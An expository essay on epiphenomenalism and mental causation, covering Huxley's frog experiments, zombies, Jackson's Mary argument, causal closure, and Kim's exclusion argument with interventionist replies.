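# Does consciousness play any causal role in intelligent thought? Epiphenomenalism, natural selection and what brains are for

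## What the question asks

Epiphenomenalism is the view in philosophy of mind that events in the brain cause conscious experiences, but those experiences have no effect on the brain, the body or anything else physical. It is one answer to the question of whether consciousness plays any causal role in what people do, especially in intelligent thought, meaning reasoning, planning, problem-solving and judgement. Nearly everyone assumes that it does. People believe, for example, that the felt pain of a toothache is part of why they go to the dentist.

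The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave epiphenomenalism its classic defence in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) reports that he compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. The name probably came from medicine, where, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, an epiphenomenon was a symptom that accompanied a disease without contributing to it. Huxley's comparison is a little loose, since a whistle draws off steam that could have driven the wheels. Epiphenomenalists make the stricter claim that if an experience vanished and the brain stayed exactly as it was, nothing physical would happen differently.

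There is no agreed theory of consciousness against which to check claims about its causal role. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and they warn that researchers may be talking past one another. This is especially likely in the dispute about causal roles, because people use the same words for several different questions.

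A cook grabs a hot pan and burns a hand, pulls the hand away, says "that hurt", and some days later decides to buy an oven glove. We ordinarily think the pain explains all three acts.

### Experience and access

The cook was conscious of the burn in two senses. First, the burn felt like something. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made "what it is like" the standard phrase for this. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there is something it is like to be a conscious creature, but nothing it is like to be a table or a tree. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls this phenomenal consciousness. He concedes that no one can define it without circularity and that we can only point to examples such as seeing, tasting and being in pain. From here on, "experience" means phenomenal consciousness.

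The cook also learned that the pan is hot and the hand is hurt, and can use that information. Block calls a state access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the control of speech. He treats speech as the least important of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. The definition does not mention how a state feels.

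Block drew the distinction to expose a mistake in reasoning about blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess they can often tell, for example, whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Because they do not use this information unprompted, several writers had concluded that experience must be what makes information usable. But these patients lack access as well as experience, so a fault in the access mechanism would explain the failure equally well. Block leaves open that the missing experience causes the missing access, but that claim would need its own argument.

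Block imagines "superblindsight" to show that access could in principle occur without experience. A patient with superblindsight learns to prompt himself and finds that he knows an X is there, with no visual experience of it. Block knows of no actual case. As an example of experience without access, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. Block thinks the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. That reading is open to dispute, and Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, point out that experience and access may be two aspects of a single biological phenomenon. The distinction still matters for evidence. It is easy to show that access helps with planning, since availability for reasoning is part of what "access" means, but much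 harder to show that the felt side of a state helps.

### Three questions that are easily confused

If the question concerns experience, one version of it is whether experience has any physical effects at all. It does if the cook's pain makes the pulse race or helps to produce the sound "that hurt".

Whether experience affects intelligent thought is a narrower question than whether it has any physical effects. The pain might quicken the pulse and cause a cry without contributing to the reasoning that led to buying a glove. If thinking takes place in the brain, an experience that affects thinking has a physical effect, but an experience can have physical effects without affecting thought.

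A further question is whether experience does anything that the brain's information processing does not already do. Information processing here means turning signals or representations into others and finally into output, described without mentioning feeling. Block distinguishes three possibilities. Experience might merely accompany the processing, be the same thing as the processing, or be part of what carries it out.

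Block illustrates the last possibility with a hydraulic computer, which calculates using flowing water. An electrical computer could run the same calculation without water, and a description of the calculation alone would not mention water. But the hydraulic computer would stop if someone drained it. Similarly, the cook's feelings could contribute to planning a shopping trip even if some other system could plan one without feeling anything. And if the cook's feelings do contribute, it does not follow that all planning requires feelings.

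### Causing and merely accompanying

A falling barometer is regularly followed by a storm but does not cause it. A drop in air pressure causes both. Yet the barometer passes some tests that look like tests of causation. Its fall comes before the storm and reliably predicts it. It may even be true that if the barometer had not fallen, the storm would not have come, because a steady barometer normally means steady pressure.

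A barometer can't be used to change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories in which a cause is something that can be used to manipulate its effects. Turning the barometer's needle by hand leaves the storm as it was, whereas changing the air pressure would alter both the needle and the storm.

The cook's case can fit either of the same two patterns. P1 is the brain's response to the burn, M is the pain, and P2 is the next brain event on the way to the words "that hurt". In the epiphenomenalist diagram, arrows run from P1 to both M and P2, but none leaves M, so the pain is in the same position as the barometer. In the interactionist diagram, a single chain runs from P1 to M to P2. In both, P2 causes further brain events and finally speech.

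Neither an onlooker nor the cook would see any difference between the two, because burn, pain and words always come in the same order, and in both diagrams the words would not have come without the pain. The obvious test, equivalent to turning the needle, would be to remove the pain, keep P1 exactly as it was, and listen for the words. Nobody knows how to do this. An anaesthetic removes pain by acting on the nervous system, so it changes the physical causes too. This is why so much of the debate consists of argument and no single experiment has settled it.

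### Effects and functions

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors make use of the noise, but it is not why hearts spread through the animal kingdom. Biologists therefore separate what a trait does from what it is for. Fitch and colleagues distinguish a trait's selected effects, which explain why natural selection favoured it, from its causal role in the organism today. The two can come to differ. The ancestors of ostriches used their wing feathers to fly, but ostriches may now use them for display or to regulate their temperature.

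Pain could likewise have effects that are not part of any function. The pain in the throbbing hand may keep the cook awake (supposing it does anything), but pain need not have evolved to do that. A trait cannot have a selected function without having effects, because natural selection can favour a trait only through its effects. An experience without effects could still have evolved, but only as a by-product of useful brain events. Evidence that experience has a selected function would therefore also be evidence that it has effects.

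### The zombie

Philosophers often state their positions using an imaginary creature called a zombie. A zombie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains the term, is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. The cook's zombie twin grips the pan, pulls away, says "that hurt" and later buys the glove, but never feels anything. The physical match has to be complete, because a robot that only behaved like the cook would trouble few physicalists. Many of them accept that such behaviour can occur without feeling.

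Philosophers disagree about whether zombies could exist, though hardly anyone thinks they do. Saul Kripke asked whether God, after creating the whole physical universe, would have had more work to do to provide for consciousness. If so, a purely physical copy of this world would be a zombie world. G. F. Stout had described such a world in 1931, with human bodies building bridges, writing books and arguing about materialism while no one experienced anything. He thought that epiphenomenalists were committed to finding this credible, and that doing so was contrary to common sense.

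In 1996, David Chalmers used the idea of zombies to argue against physicalism. He argued that zombies are conceivable, meaning that no amount of reflection reveals a contradiction in their description, and that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible. If both claims are true, zombies are possible, and experience must be something over and above the physical facts.

Critics attack both premises. Daniel Dennett replied that people who claim to conceive of a zombie have not imagined it thoroughly enough, because consciousness is a large collection of informational capacities and a complete duplicate would have them all. Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible, since someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water that is not H2O, even though such water is impossible. The reasoning also seems to work equally well in reverse. It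 seems conceivable that the physical facts alone make a duplicate of the cook conscious, and if that is possible, zombies are not. Chalmers has to deny that this is really conceivable, which is hard to do without weakening the case that zombies are. The argument is not strong enough to refute physicalism by itself, but the idea of a zombie is still useful for sorting views.

### Five positions

Interactionists hold that experiences are not physical but cause physical events. René Descartes, the best-known interactionist, thought that the mind could move the body by making small changes in the brain's pineal gland. An interactionist expects that a cook without conscious experience would behave differently in the actual world, but allows that zombies might be possible in a world where physical causes alone produced behavior.

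Epiphenomenalists hold that experiences are non-physical, are caused by brain events, and have no physical effects. The cook's zombie twin would say the same words and buy the same glove, for the same physical reasons. The main motive for the view is causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.

Physicalists hold that experiences are physical events or consist entirely of them. On this view, the cook's pain is an event in the cook's body, most likely in the brain, and no physical duplicate of the cook could lack it.

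Functionalists hold that a state's causes and effects are what make it a pain. On this view, anything with the right organisation would be in pain, whatever it was made of. Zombies are therefore impossible, because a zombie would have that organisation. Many functionalists are also physicalists.

Illusionists hold that experience, as philosophers describe it, only seems to exist. Frankish (2016) argues in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* that introspection gives people a partial and distorted view of their sensory states, so that complex physical features appear as simple felt qualities.

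Some critics misread illusionism as denying consciousness itself, as Frankish (2024) notes in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*. Frankish accepts that people are zombies in the technical sense, since they lack what zombies lack by definition, but rejects the usual picture of zombies as having no inner life. On this account, having an inner life means having the kind of self-awareness that produces the illusion. The illusion can also be powerful, and Frankish compares its influence to that of stories and ideas, which affect people whether or not what they describe is real.

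| Position | Does experience have physical effects? | Does it have effects in intelligent thought? | Does it do anything that information processing does not already do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Yes | Usually yes | Yes, it changes what the brain does |
| Epiphenomenalism | No | No | No |
| Physicalism | Yes | Depends on which physical events are experiences | No separate task, though it may help to carry the processing out |
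| Functionalism | Yes | Yes, if the state's role includes reasoning | No, it is part of the processing |
| Illusionism | Felt qualities do not; the states people call experiences do | Felt qualities do not; the states people call experiences can | No |

Experiments can add most to the physicalist's answer about thought. If pain is a brain process, it has whatever effects that process has, but those effects might reach the pulse and the vocal cords without reaching the parts of the brain that plan. The five positions are not the only ones. *Illuminating consciousness* lists idealism and dual-aspect monism alongside physicalism and dualism, and some philosophers take experience, or something close to it, to be a basic ingredient of matter.

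### Every experience, or one that comes too late

Epiphenomenalism is a claim about all experience, so it is much stronger than the claim that a particular conscious state comes too late to cause a particular action. People who touch a hot pan sometimes pull their hand away before they feel any pain, and pain that has not yet begun cannot have caused the movement. But the pain does come before they say "that hurt", and days before they buy the glove, so its timing does not rule it out as a cause of either.

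The experiments on conscious urges to move, which seem to come after the brain has begun preparing the movement, bear on a claim of this weaker kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism, these results do not show that consciousness has no effects, and they leave open whether conscious episodes help to cause people's reports of them. An interactionist or a physicalist could accept all these findings. Timing cannot refute epiphenomenalism either, because both causal diagrams predict a pain that comes a full second before the words.

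## The argument that experience does nothing

### Huxley's frogs and the French sergeant

Huxley made his case for epiphenomenalism in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, an 1874 lecture to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The lecture starts from Descartes, who held that animals are machines with no consciousness. Descartes had noticed that people do many useful things without thinking, such as throwing out their hands to protect their heads when they fall. He reasoned that if a mechanism can do that much in a human being, a similar mechanism might do everything that an animal does.

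Huxley thought the physiology of his day made this reasoning much stronger. A man with a severed spinal cord cannot feel or move his legs, yet they draw up if someone tickles his feet. If an experimenter severs a frog's spinal cord and dabs acid on its side, below the cut, the frog wipes the acid off with the nearest foot. If the experimenter holds that foot, the frog eventually reaches across with the other one.

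Huxley also repeated the physiologist Friedrich Goltz's experiments on frogs with the front part of the brain removed. Such a frog sits still indefinitely and will starve rather than feed itself, but it swims if thrown into water. If the hand it is sitting on slowly turns over, it climbs carefully over the edge and balances on the back of the hand. When prodded, it jumps, and it avoids a book standing between it and the light, although it otherwise seems blind.

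For a human parallel, Huxley used a case that the French doctor Mesnet had just published. A bullet had fractured a sergeant's skull during the Franco-Prussian War. Every two to four weeks the man went into an abnormal state that lasted 15 to 30 hours. He walked about, ate, smoked and dressed himself, but did not react to pins or electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once, in this state, he wrote to his general to recommend himself for a medal. As the sergeant wrote, Mesnet kept pulling away the top sheet, until the one that remained held only the signature. The sergeant then went through the motions of rereading the letter, and wrote corrections where the missing words would have been.

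These cases show that complicated and useful behaviour is possible without the front of the brain, or in someone who shows no sign of pain. Huxley had to infer that consciousness was absent. Severe injury to the front of the human brain abolishes consciousness, so he thought it highly probable that a frog without that part has none. He admitted that nobody can strictly prove whether any creature but themselves is conscious, and that the sergeant may have been having something like a dream. The sergeant's case is probably the weaker evidence. When Mesnet put a screen between the man's eyes and his hands, the writing became illegible and then stopped, so the man was using his sight, and he may well have been seeing the page in the ordinary conscious way.

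Even if the frog and the sergeant were unconscious, consciousness could still have effects when it is present. A pianist who can play a memorised piece in the dark still uses her eyes to read a new score. Huxley wrote that the frog performs "quite as well without consciousness", but this is true only of actions such as swimming and balancing. The frog no longer feeds itself or moves unprompted. The operation also destroyed a lot of brain tissue, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the loss of consciousness contributed to these failures.

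Huxley nevertheless concluded that consciousness has no influence on the body. He thought it easy to show that changes in the nerves cause feelings, because anyone can test this by sticking a pin in themselves. He saw no evidence of causation in the other direction. Here he compared consciousness to the steam whistle. For readers who believed that animals have souls, he also compared the soul to the bell of a clock and consciousness to the sound of the bell, which has no effect on the works that make it ring. He then extended the conclusion to people, arguing that the feeling of willing an action is only a "symbol" of the brain state that causes the action. He did not think this ruled out free will, because he considered people free if they can do what they want.

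The frog experiments alone could not support such a general conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huxley already believed that living bodies are purely physical mechanisms and that the mind is not physical. Anyone who believes both will find it hard to give the mind any causal role. The Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet had described a similar view in 1755, with the soul as a mere spectator of the body's movements. Modern epiphenomenalists argue directly from Huxley's two beliefs.

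### The argument in four steps

The argument can be put like this:

1. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause (causal closure).
2. Experiences are not physical.
3. Actions do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore, experiences do not cause actions.

Suppose the cook with the burnt hand says "that hurt". Muscles produce the sound, nerve signals make the muscles contract, and activity in the brain sets off the nerve signals. According to the first premise, physical causes are enough to account for every step. According to the second, the pain is not one of those causes. The pain could then only be an extra cause of something that was going to happen anyway, and the third premise rules that out. The same reasoning applies to a racing pulse or any other physical effect, so it leads to epiphenomenalism in general. Physicalists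 avoid this conclusion by rejecting the second premise, although the exclusion argument raises a similar problem for some of them.

The third premise allows for occasional exceptions, such as when two members of a firing squad each fire a shot that would have been fatal by itself. But if pain and brain activity were each enough to cause the same words, every conscious action would have two sufficient causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to reject this idea. The extra causes aren't needed to explain anything. If physical causes are always sufficient, nobody could ever have evidence that a non-physical cause was also at work. And opponents of epiphenomenalism want pain to make a difference, but the cook would have said the same words without it if the brain activity alone would have produced them.

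The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt observed in 1912 that even a simple sensation depends on a very complicated combination of nerve processes. The nerve processes that cause behaviour are complicated too, so it seems natural to suppose that the first set leads directly to the second. If the sensation is a link between them, a complicated event has to produce something simple, which then has to produce something complicated again. This makes the epiphenomenalist's account look more economical, but only slightly, because a simple event can have complicated effects when the machinery is already in place, as when someone presses the start button on a washing machine.

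### Mary and the colour red

The best-known argument for the second premise comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. He believed that zombies were possible but knew that many people sincerely denied it, so he looked for an argument they would find harder to resist. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths of light reach the eye from a ripe tomato, what they do to the brain, and how the brain then produces the word "red". One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato.

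Jackson thought it obvious that Mary would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical and that physicalism is false.

The usual physicalist reply is that Mary changes when she leaves the room but does not discover a new fact. Someone who knows all about swimming from books still gains an ability when they first manage to swim, and Mary may similarly gain the ability to recognise and imagine red. Or she may gain a new way of thinking about a brain state she already knew under its scientific description, as someone can know a good deal about Samuel Clemens and then meet him under the name Mark Twain. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that Jackson used "knows about" for two different kinds of knowledge. *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recounts Jackson's answer that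 what matters is what Mary knows, whatever kind of knowledge it is. It does seem to most people that she comes across a new property, and physicalists owe some explanation of why it seems that way.

Jackson later came to think he was wrong. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he points out that Mary's knowledge of what red is like must have come from somewhere. Seeing red affects her brain and leaves a memory trace, and all the causes involved are physical. He also thinks people should not hold opinions that go beyond what is needed to explain how they came to hold them. If physical causes fully explain why Mary believes what she does about red, her belief gives her no reason to think anything non-physical exists.

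He also tried to explain why the case is so persuasive. Some facts concern how many things relate to one another, such as whether today's weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, and learning them normally requires collecting a lot of information. He suggests that sensory experience delivers such information all at once, so it seems to Mary that she has met a simple new property when she has actually received complicated physical information very quickly.

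Jackson's new position challenges the four-step argument because he uses something very like its first premise against the second. A dualist can reply that people know their experiences directly, rather than through the effects of those experiences, but this claim needs its own defence. Academic philosophers remain divided over physicalism. According to Scientific American, surveys suggest that slightly more than half accept it and about a third reject it.

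### Could a mind move a neuron?

Interactionists have to reject causal closure, and logic alone can't refute them. The reference article *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* notes that closure is an empirical claim.

The evidence for it built up slowly. Many nineteenth-century biologists believed that a vital force animated living things, but this idea died out, and researchers who studied the nervous system never found the mind influencing it. According to *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a summary on the Brains blog, the philosopher David Papineau argues that the evidence became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century, and that this is why physicalism became the dominant view at about that time.

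A violation of closure might show up in a single neuron. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, which happens when enough charged particles flow in through channels. Suppose a physicist knew everything physical about one of the cook's neurons and its surroundings, and correctly calculated from the known laws that the voltage should stop just short of the threshold. If the neuron fired anyway, and if neurons did this regularly when people were in pain and at no other time, closure would probably be false. Nobody has observed anything like this, but nobody has measured a living brain precisely enough to rule it out, so the case for closure relies on extrapolating from simpler systems where the known laws have always held.

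Since Leibniz's time, critics have argued that a non-physical mind could not move matter without violating the conservation of energy. This is a weaker objection than it sounds. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, explains that conservation laws depend on symmetries. Energy is conserved when the laws governing a system stay the same over time. In classical mechanics, physicists derive a system's motion from a function called the Lagrangian, L, and its energy E changes at the rate

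dE/dt = −∂L/∂t.

If L does not depend explicitly on time, the right-hand side is zero and energy is conserved. But a mind that acts on a particular brain at a particular moment would be an outside influence that varies with time, so energy would not be conserved in that brain at that moment. Anyone who insists that energy is always conserved in brains is assuming that no such influence exists, which is the point at issue.

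Some dualists have tried to show that minds could act without disturbing the conservation of energy. Cucu and Pitts argue in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (2019) that this is the wrong defence, and that interactionists should accept that energy is not conserved where minds act. This would not undermine the rest of physics because, as Pitts emphasises in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (2019), conservation applies to each place separately. A small change in a neuron would not stop energy from being conserved in the next room. But why has nobody detected such changes? The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, who has no sympathy for dualism, says that they might be very small, but that interactionists have to show that this is likely.

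General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, makes interactionism harder to defend. Some writers had claimed that it helps, arguing that energy is not strictly conserved in the theory, so a mind could act on matter without violating a conservation law. Pitts calculated the opposite. Einstein's equations can hold only if energy and momentum balance in a certain way at every point, and an influence from outside physics tends to upset that balance. In the simplest model, where the mind's influence is a single number at each point in space and time, the number has to be the same everywhere and at all times. A human mind acts only at particular places and times, so its influence would have to be zero. The result is less restrictive in more complicated models, and it does not rule out interactionism.

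The physicist Sean Carroll raises a more general challenge. Electrons at everyday energies follow well-tested equations, and a soul that pushed on the electrons in a brain would mean adding something to those equations. Carroll (2021), in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, argues that the success of known physics should make us sceptical of such additions. *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, also by Carroll, asks anyone who proposes one to write down the equations. By contrast, Koksvik's *In Defence of Interactionism* argues that there is no credible evidence for closure. That seems too strong, since a long record of finding only physical causes is evidence, even if much of it is indirect. But interactionists need not propose a new force that pushes particles around. Dimitrijević (2019) argues that the usual arguments for closure work only against such forces,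 and that a mind might instead redistribute existing energy.

### Two proposals for how minds might act

The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who wrote *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), proposed that the mind might act on the brain at the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe the proposal in *From Maps to Metabolism*. When a signal arrives at a synapse, chance determines whether the chemical that carries it across is released. Eccles suggested that the mind selects among the outcomes that physics leaves open, without adding energy. He and the physicist Friedrich Beck later worked out a version in which mental units called "psychons", each linked to a bundle of about a hundred neurons, change the probability of release through a quantum process.

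The proposal relies on a gap in closure as stated above, because the principle covers only events that have a sufficient cause, and a chance event has none. But defenders of closure can remove this gap by adding that physical causes fix the probability of every physical event. Suppose that a synapse releases its chemical 30 per cent of the time, given its physical state. If a decision to raise an arm increases this to 35 per cent, the probability given by physics was wrong, and in principle someone could discover this by counting releases. If releases at this synapse and all the others follow exactly the pattern that physics predicts, it is hard to see what the decision has contributed. So the mind can avoid adding energy, but to have an effect it must still change the probabilities that physics predicts.

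The cognitive scientist Tom Froese proposed a more recent account in *Irruption Theory* (2023). He assumes that an agent's motivations make a difference to the material processes behind its behaviour, that we cannot measure how they do so, and that those processes do not fully determine the behaviour. His working hypothesis is that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. An "irruption" is the extra unpredictability that appears when motivation is involved. Froese expects irruptions to be tiny, so he also proposes that the body amplifies them and responds to them in useful ways, since otherwise they would just be noise.

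Froese suggests measuring irruptions by the entropy of brain activity, meaning how unpredictable a recording of it is. He cites findings that neural entropy is low in dreamless sleep and high under psychedelic drugs. These findings fit his hypothesis, but one could also expect them if closure were true. A recording can be unpredictable because it leaves out most of what is happening in the brain, or because small physical differences grow quickly into large ones. A computer's random-number generator can produce a sequence that looks unpredictable even though its program and starting state determine every digit.

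Froese makes the stronger claim explicitly in *Irruption and Absorption* (2024), arguing that when he stretches because he wants to relieve his back, some of the changes in his body cannot be derived from earlier observable material causes, even in principle. To support this, researchers would have to show that some unpredictability remains after accounting for the physical causes, and that it increases with motivation. High entropy alone would not be enough. Froese leaves the experiential side of motivation for later work, so even a successful test would not yet show that the felt quality of pain or desire has effects.

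### Is the conclusion absurd?

Many people find it obvious that pain affects what people do, and feel that any argument concluding that pain never makes anyone cry out must contain a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the shortest argument against epiphenomenalism and suggests that it may have persuaded more people than any other.

Epiphenomenalists reply that pain may be like a falling barometer, which regularly comes before a storm without causing it. Jackson makes the same point with a fist fight in a Western. On the screen, Lee Marvin's fist moves and then John Wayne's head jerks back, but the film and the projector produce both images. Jackson, who still defended epiphenomenalism in 1982, thought brain events might produce both pain and behaviour in the same way. He also replied to the objection that natural selection could not have favoured something useless.

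A related complaint is that if epiphenomenalism were true, our actions would not be our own. But epiphenomenalists can still distinguish between raising an arm and having someone else lift it, because different things happen in the brain in each case. They can also distinguish between actions that result from normal deliberation and those that result from disease or manipulation.

The cinema example shows only that appearances could mislead us about pain. We know that the fist on screen doesn't move the head because we can examine the projector, and because the head would still jerk back if someone blocked the part of the beam that shows the fist. We have no comparable test for the cook's pain, so the reason for thinking that pain is like the image of the fist has to come from the four-step argument, which is only as convincing as its least convincing premise. Someone who is more certain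 that pain affects behaviour than that experience is non-physical, or that closure is true, can reasonably reject one of those premises. Jackson eventually saw his own defence of epiphenomenalism this way, telling The Philosophers' Magazine that it had been "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

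## Whether experience can cause anything if it is physical

Physicalists think they have a simple answer to the argument for epiphenomenalism. If the cook's pain is an event in the brain, it can cause the words "that hurt" without breaking any law of physics.

But a cause usually works through some of its features and not others. In an example from Crane's *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, someone burns a hand on a red-hot poker because it is hot, not because it is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) points out that when a soprano's high note shatters a glass, only the acoustic properties of the sound matter, not the meaning of the word she sings. The event in the cook's brain consists of certain neurons firing at certain rates, and it is also a pain, with a particular feel. We can accept that this event caused the words and still ask whether its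 being a pain had anything to do with it. Perhaps its painfulness is like the colour of the poker, which is a reliable sign of heat but does not cause the burn.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought this question was confused. He held that every mental event is a physical event, and that an event has the same effects however we describe it. Asking whether a decision moved a finger because it was mental or because it was physical would be like asking whether it did so because someone described it in English or in German. His critics, including Jaegwon Kim, objected that an event's properties make a difference to what it causes. A hot poker, for example, seems to burn people because it is hot, regardless of how we describe it.

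A physicalist can also answer by identifying mental properties with physical ones, as well as mental events with physical events. Being in pain would then be the same thing as having certain neurons fire in a certain pattern, just as being water is the same thing as being H2O, and it would make no sense to ask which of the two caused the behavior that follows. Many physicalists have been unwilling to accept this, because creatures with very different brains seem able to feel pain.

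### One pain, many kinds of brain

For functionalists, pain is whatever state results from tissue damage and leads to moaning, attempts to repair the damage, and the belief that one is in pain. A certain pattern of brain activity plays this role in the cook, but something quite different may play it in an octopus. Philosophers call whatever plays the role in a particular creature the "realiser" of the pain, and the idea that one mental property can have many realisers "multiple realisation".

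If the octopus can be in pain without having the human pattern of activity, being in pain can't be the same property as having that pattern. It also can't be identical to both the human pattern and the octopus pattern, because then the two patterns would be identical to each other. Many philosophers have therefore become non-reductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones but are not identical to them.

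Kim and David Lewis suggested another interpretation, that "pain" may name several properties, including pain-in-humans and pain-in-octopuses, each identical to its own physical property. The drawback is that the cook and the octopus then have two different properties that resemble each other, rather than a single shared property of being in pain.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim argued that non-reductive physicalists can't explain how mental properties cause anything. Let M be the cook's pain, P the brain state that realises it, and P\* the next brain state on the way to the words. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out Kim's premises of supervenience, closure and exclusion. With the claim that Kim was attacking added to them, the argument goes like this:

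1. M supervenes on P, meaning that every mental state has a physical base and cannot change unless something physical changes (supervenience).
2. M is not identical to P (distinctness).
3. P\* has a sufficient physical cause, namely P (causal closure).
4. An effect that has a sufficient physical cause does not also have a separate mental cause, except perhaps in rare coincidences (exclusion).
5. Therefore, M does not cause P\*.

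The same problem arises if the pain's supposed effect is another mental state, such as the decision to buy an oven glove. The decision also needs a realiser, and once that brain state occurs, so does the decision, whatever came before. The pain could therefore cause the decision only by causing its realiser, and P already causes that.

Kim did not conclude that the mind is powerless. In a summary of his book *Mind in a Physical World*, he writes that any physicalist who wants the mind to have causal power must accept reductionism, which means giving up the second premise.

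The argument seems to prove too much. A heart can be made of muscle or of plastic and metal, so the property of being a heart has many possible realisers. By Kim's reasoning, that property would cause nothing either, and nor would the properties that geologists and meteorologists study. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument contains a mistake, and they are probably right. But we still need to find the mistake, because the problem was to understand how a property that depends on physical properties could add anything to what they already cause.

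The exclusion premise is the obvious one to question. It rests on the thought that cases like the firing squad, in which two independent causes converge on one effect, must be rare. But a pain and the brain state that realises it are not independent in the way that two shots are.

### Cutting the tails off mice

Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that exclusion arguments rely on an impossible test. They compared the mind to a case in biology where the test makes sense. Mice with long tails tend to have offspring with long tails, which raises the question of whether the parents' tails are the cause. The biologist August Weismann settled this kind of question by cutting off the parents' tails. This left their genes unchanged, and the offspring grew tails of the usual length. The genes cause the tails in both generations, and the parents' tails have no effect on their offspring's.

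To treat the cook's pain in the same way, we would have to remove the pain, leave its realiser in place and see whether the cook still spoke. But if the brain state realises the pain, this is impossible even in principle, because anyone in that brain state is in pain. So it is unreasonable to complain that the pain contributes nothing beyond what its realiser does. Shapiro and Sober think we should hold fixed the common causes of the pain and the words, but not the pain's own realiser.

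This removes one reason for thinking that pain does nothing, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it gives no reason to think that pain has effects. *Defending the piggyback principle against Shapiro and Sober's empirical approach* (Baltimore 2010) defends the principle they attack, which says that a property with no causal powers beyond those of its physical base does not cause the effect, unless it is identical to the base. Anyone who finds that principle obvious will say that the impossibility of the experiment shows only how closely pain depends on its physical base.

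### What an intervention can change

Shapiro and Sober used James Woodward's "interventionist" theory of causation, which develops the idea that we can use causes to change their effects. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while we hold fixed everything that is not on a causal path from X to Y. An intervention must take control of X, affect Y only through X, and be statistically independent of Y's other causes. A painkiller trial would break the last rule if the doctors gave the drug only to patients who were already recovering.

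Baumgartner shows in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that these rules lead back to Kim's conclusion. If M causes P\*, it must be possible to change M independently of any other cause of P\* that does not work through M. P is such a cause, because P realises M but does not cause it, so the causal path from P to P\* does not pass through M. But M cannot change unless P changes, so no change in M is independent of P. Proper intervention on M is therefore impossible, and under these rules M does not cause P\*.

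Baumgartner does not believe this conclusion. He thinks scientists, not armchair philosophers, should find out whether mental properties have physical effects. He takes the proof to show a problem with either Woodward's definition or the claim that M and P are distinct.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments control for the wrong things, which fits ordinary scientific practice. Someone who heats a pan to see what happens to an egg changes the temperature by changing the motion of the molecules, and no one would ask them to hold that motion fixed. Woodward had earlier suggested that a causal claim has no clear meaning if the matching intervention is impossible. Baumgartner objects that a theory restricted in this way no longer implies that pain is powerless, but doesn't imply that it has effects either. Non-reductive physicalists want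 the claim that pain causes behaviour to be both meaningful and true.

If we follow Woodward's later advice and let the realiser vary, pain easily counts as a cause, since changing the cook's pain would change what the cook says. But every such experiment also changes the brain state, so it can't show that pain contributes anything as a separate property. How much this matters depends on whether a cause only has to make a difference when it changes, as pain does, or has to produce its effect, as some philosophers require, the way a push produces a movement. Epiphenomenalists can agree that pain is a cause in the difference-making sense and still say that the brain alone produces what the cook says.

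### Does physics say anything about causes?

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, use a similar theory of causation to question causal closure. Physical laws describe how one state of a system follows from another, but they do not pick out one thing as the cause and another as the effect. Newton's law f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration. It can equally well be written as a = f/m. We can control an object's acceleration by changing the force on it, but we can't normally control the force by changing the acceleration. To record this one-way relation, they write

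a := f/m,

where ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side. They call a description with such arrows the "causal stance" and one without them the "physical stance". Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, argue that Kim confused the two. In their view physics requires determinism, meaning that physical states alone fix later physical states. Closure is a claim about causes, so it does not follow from physics alone.

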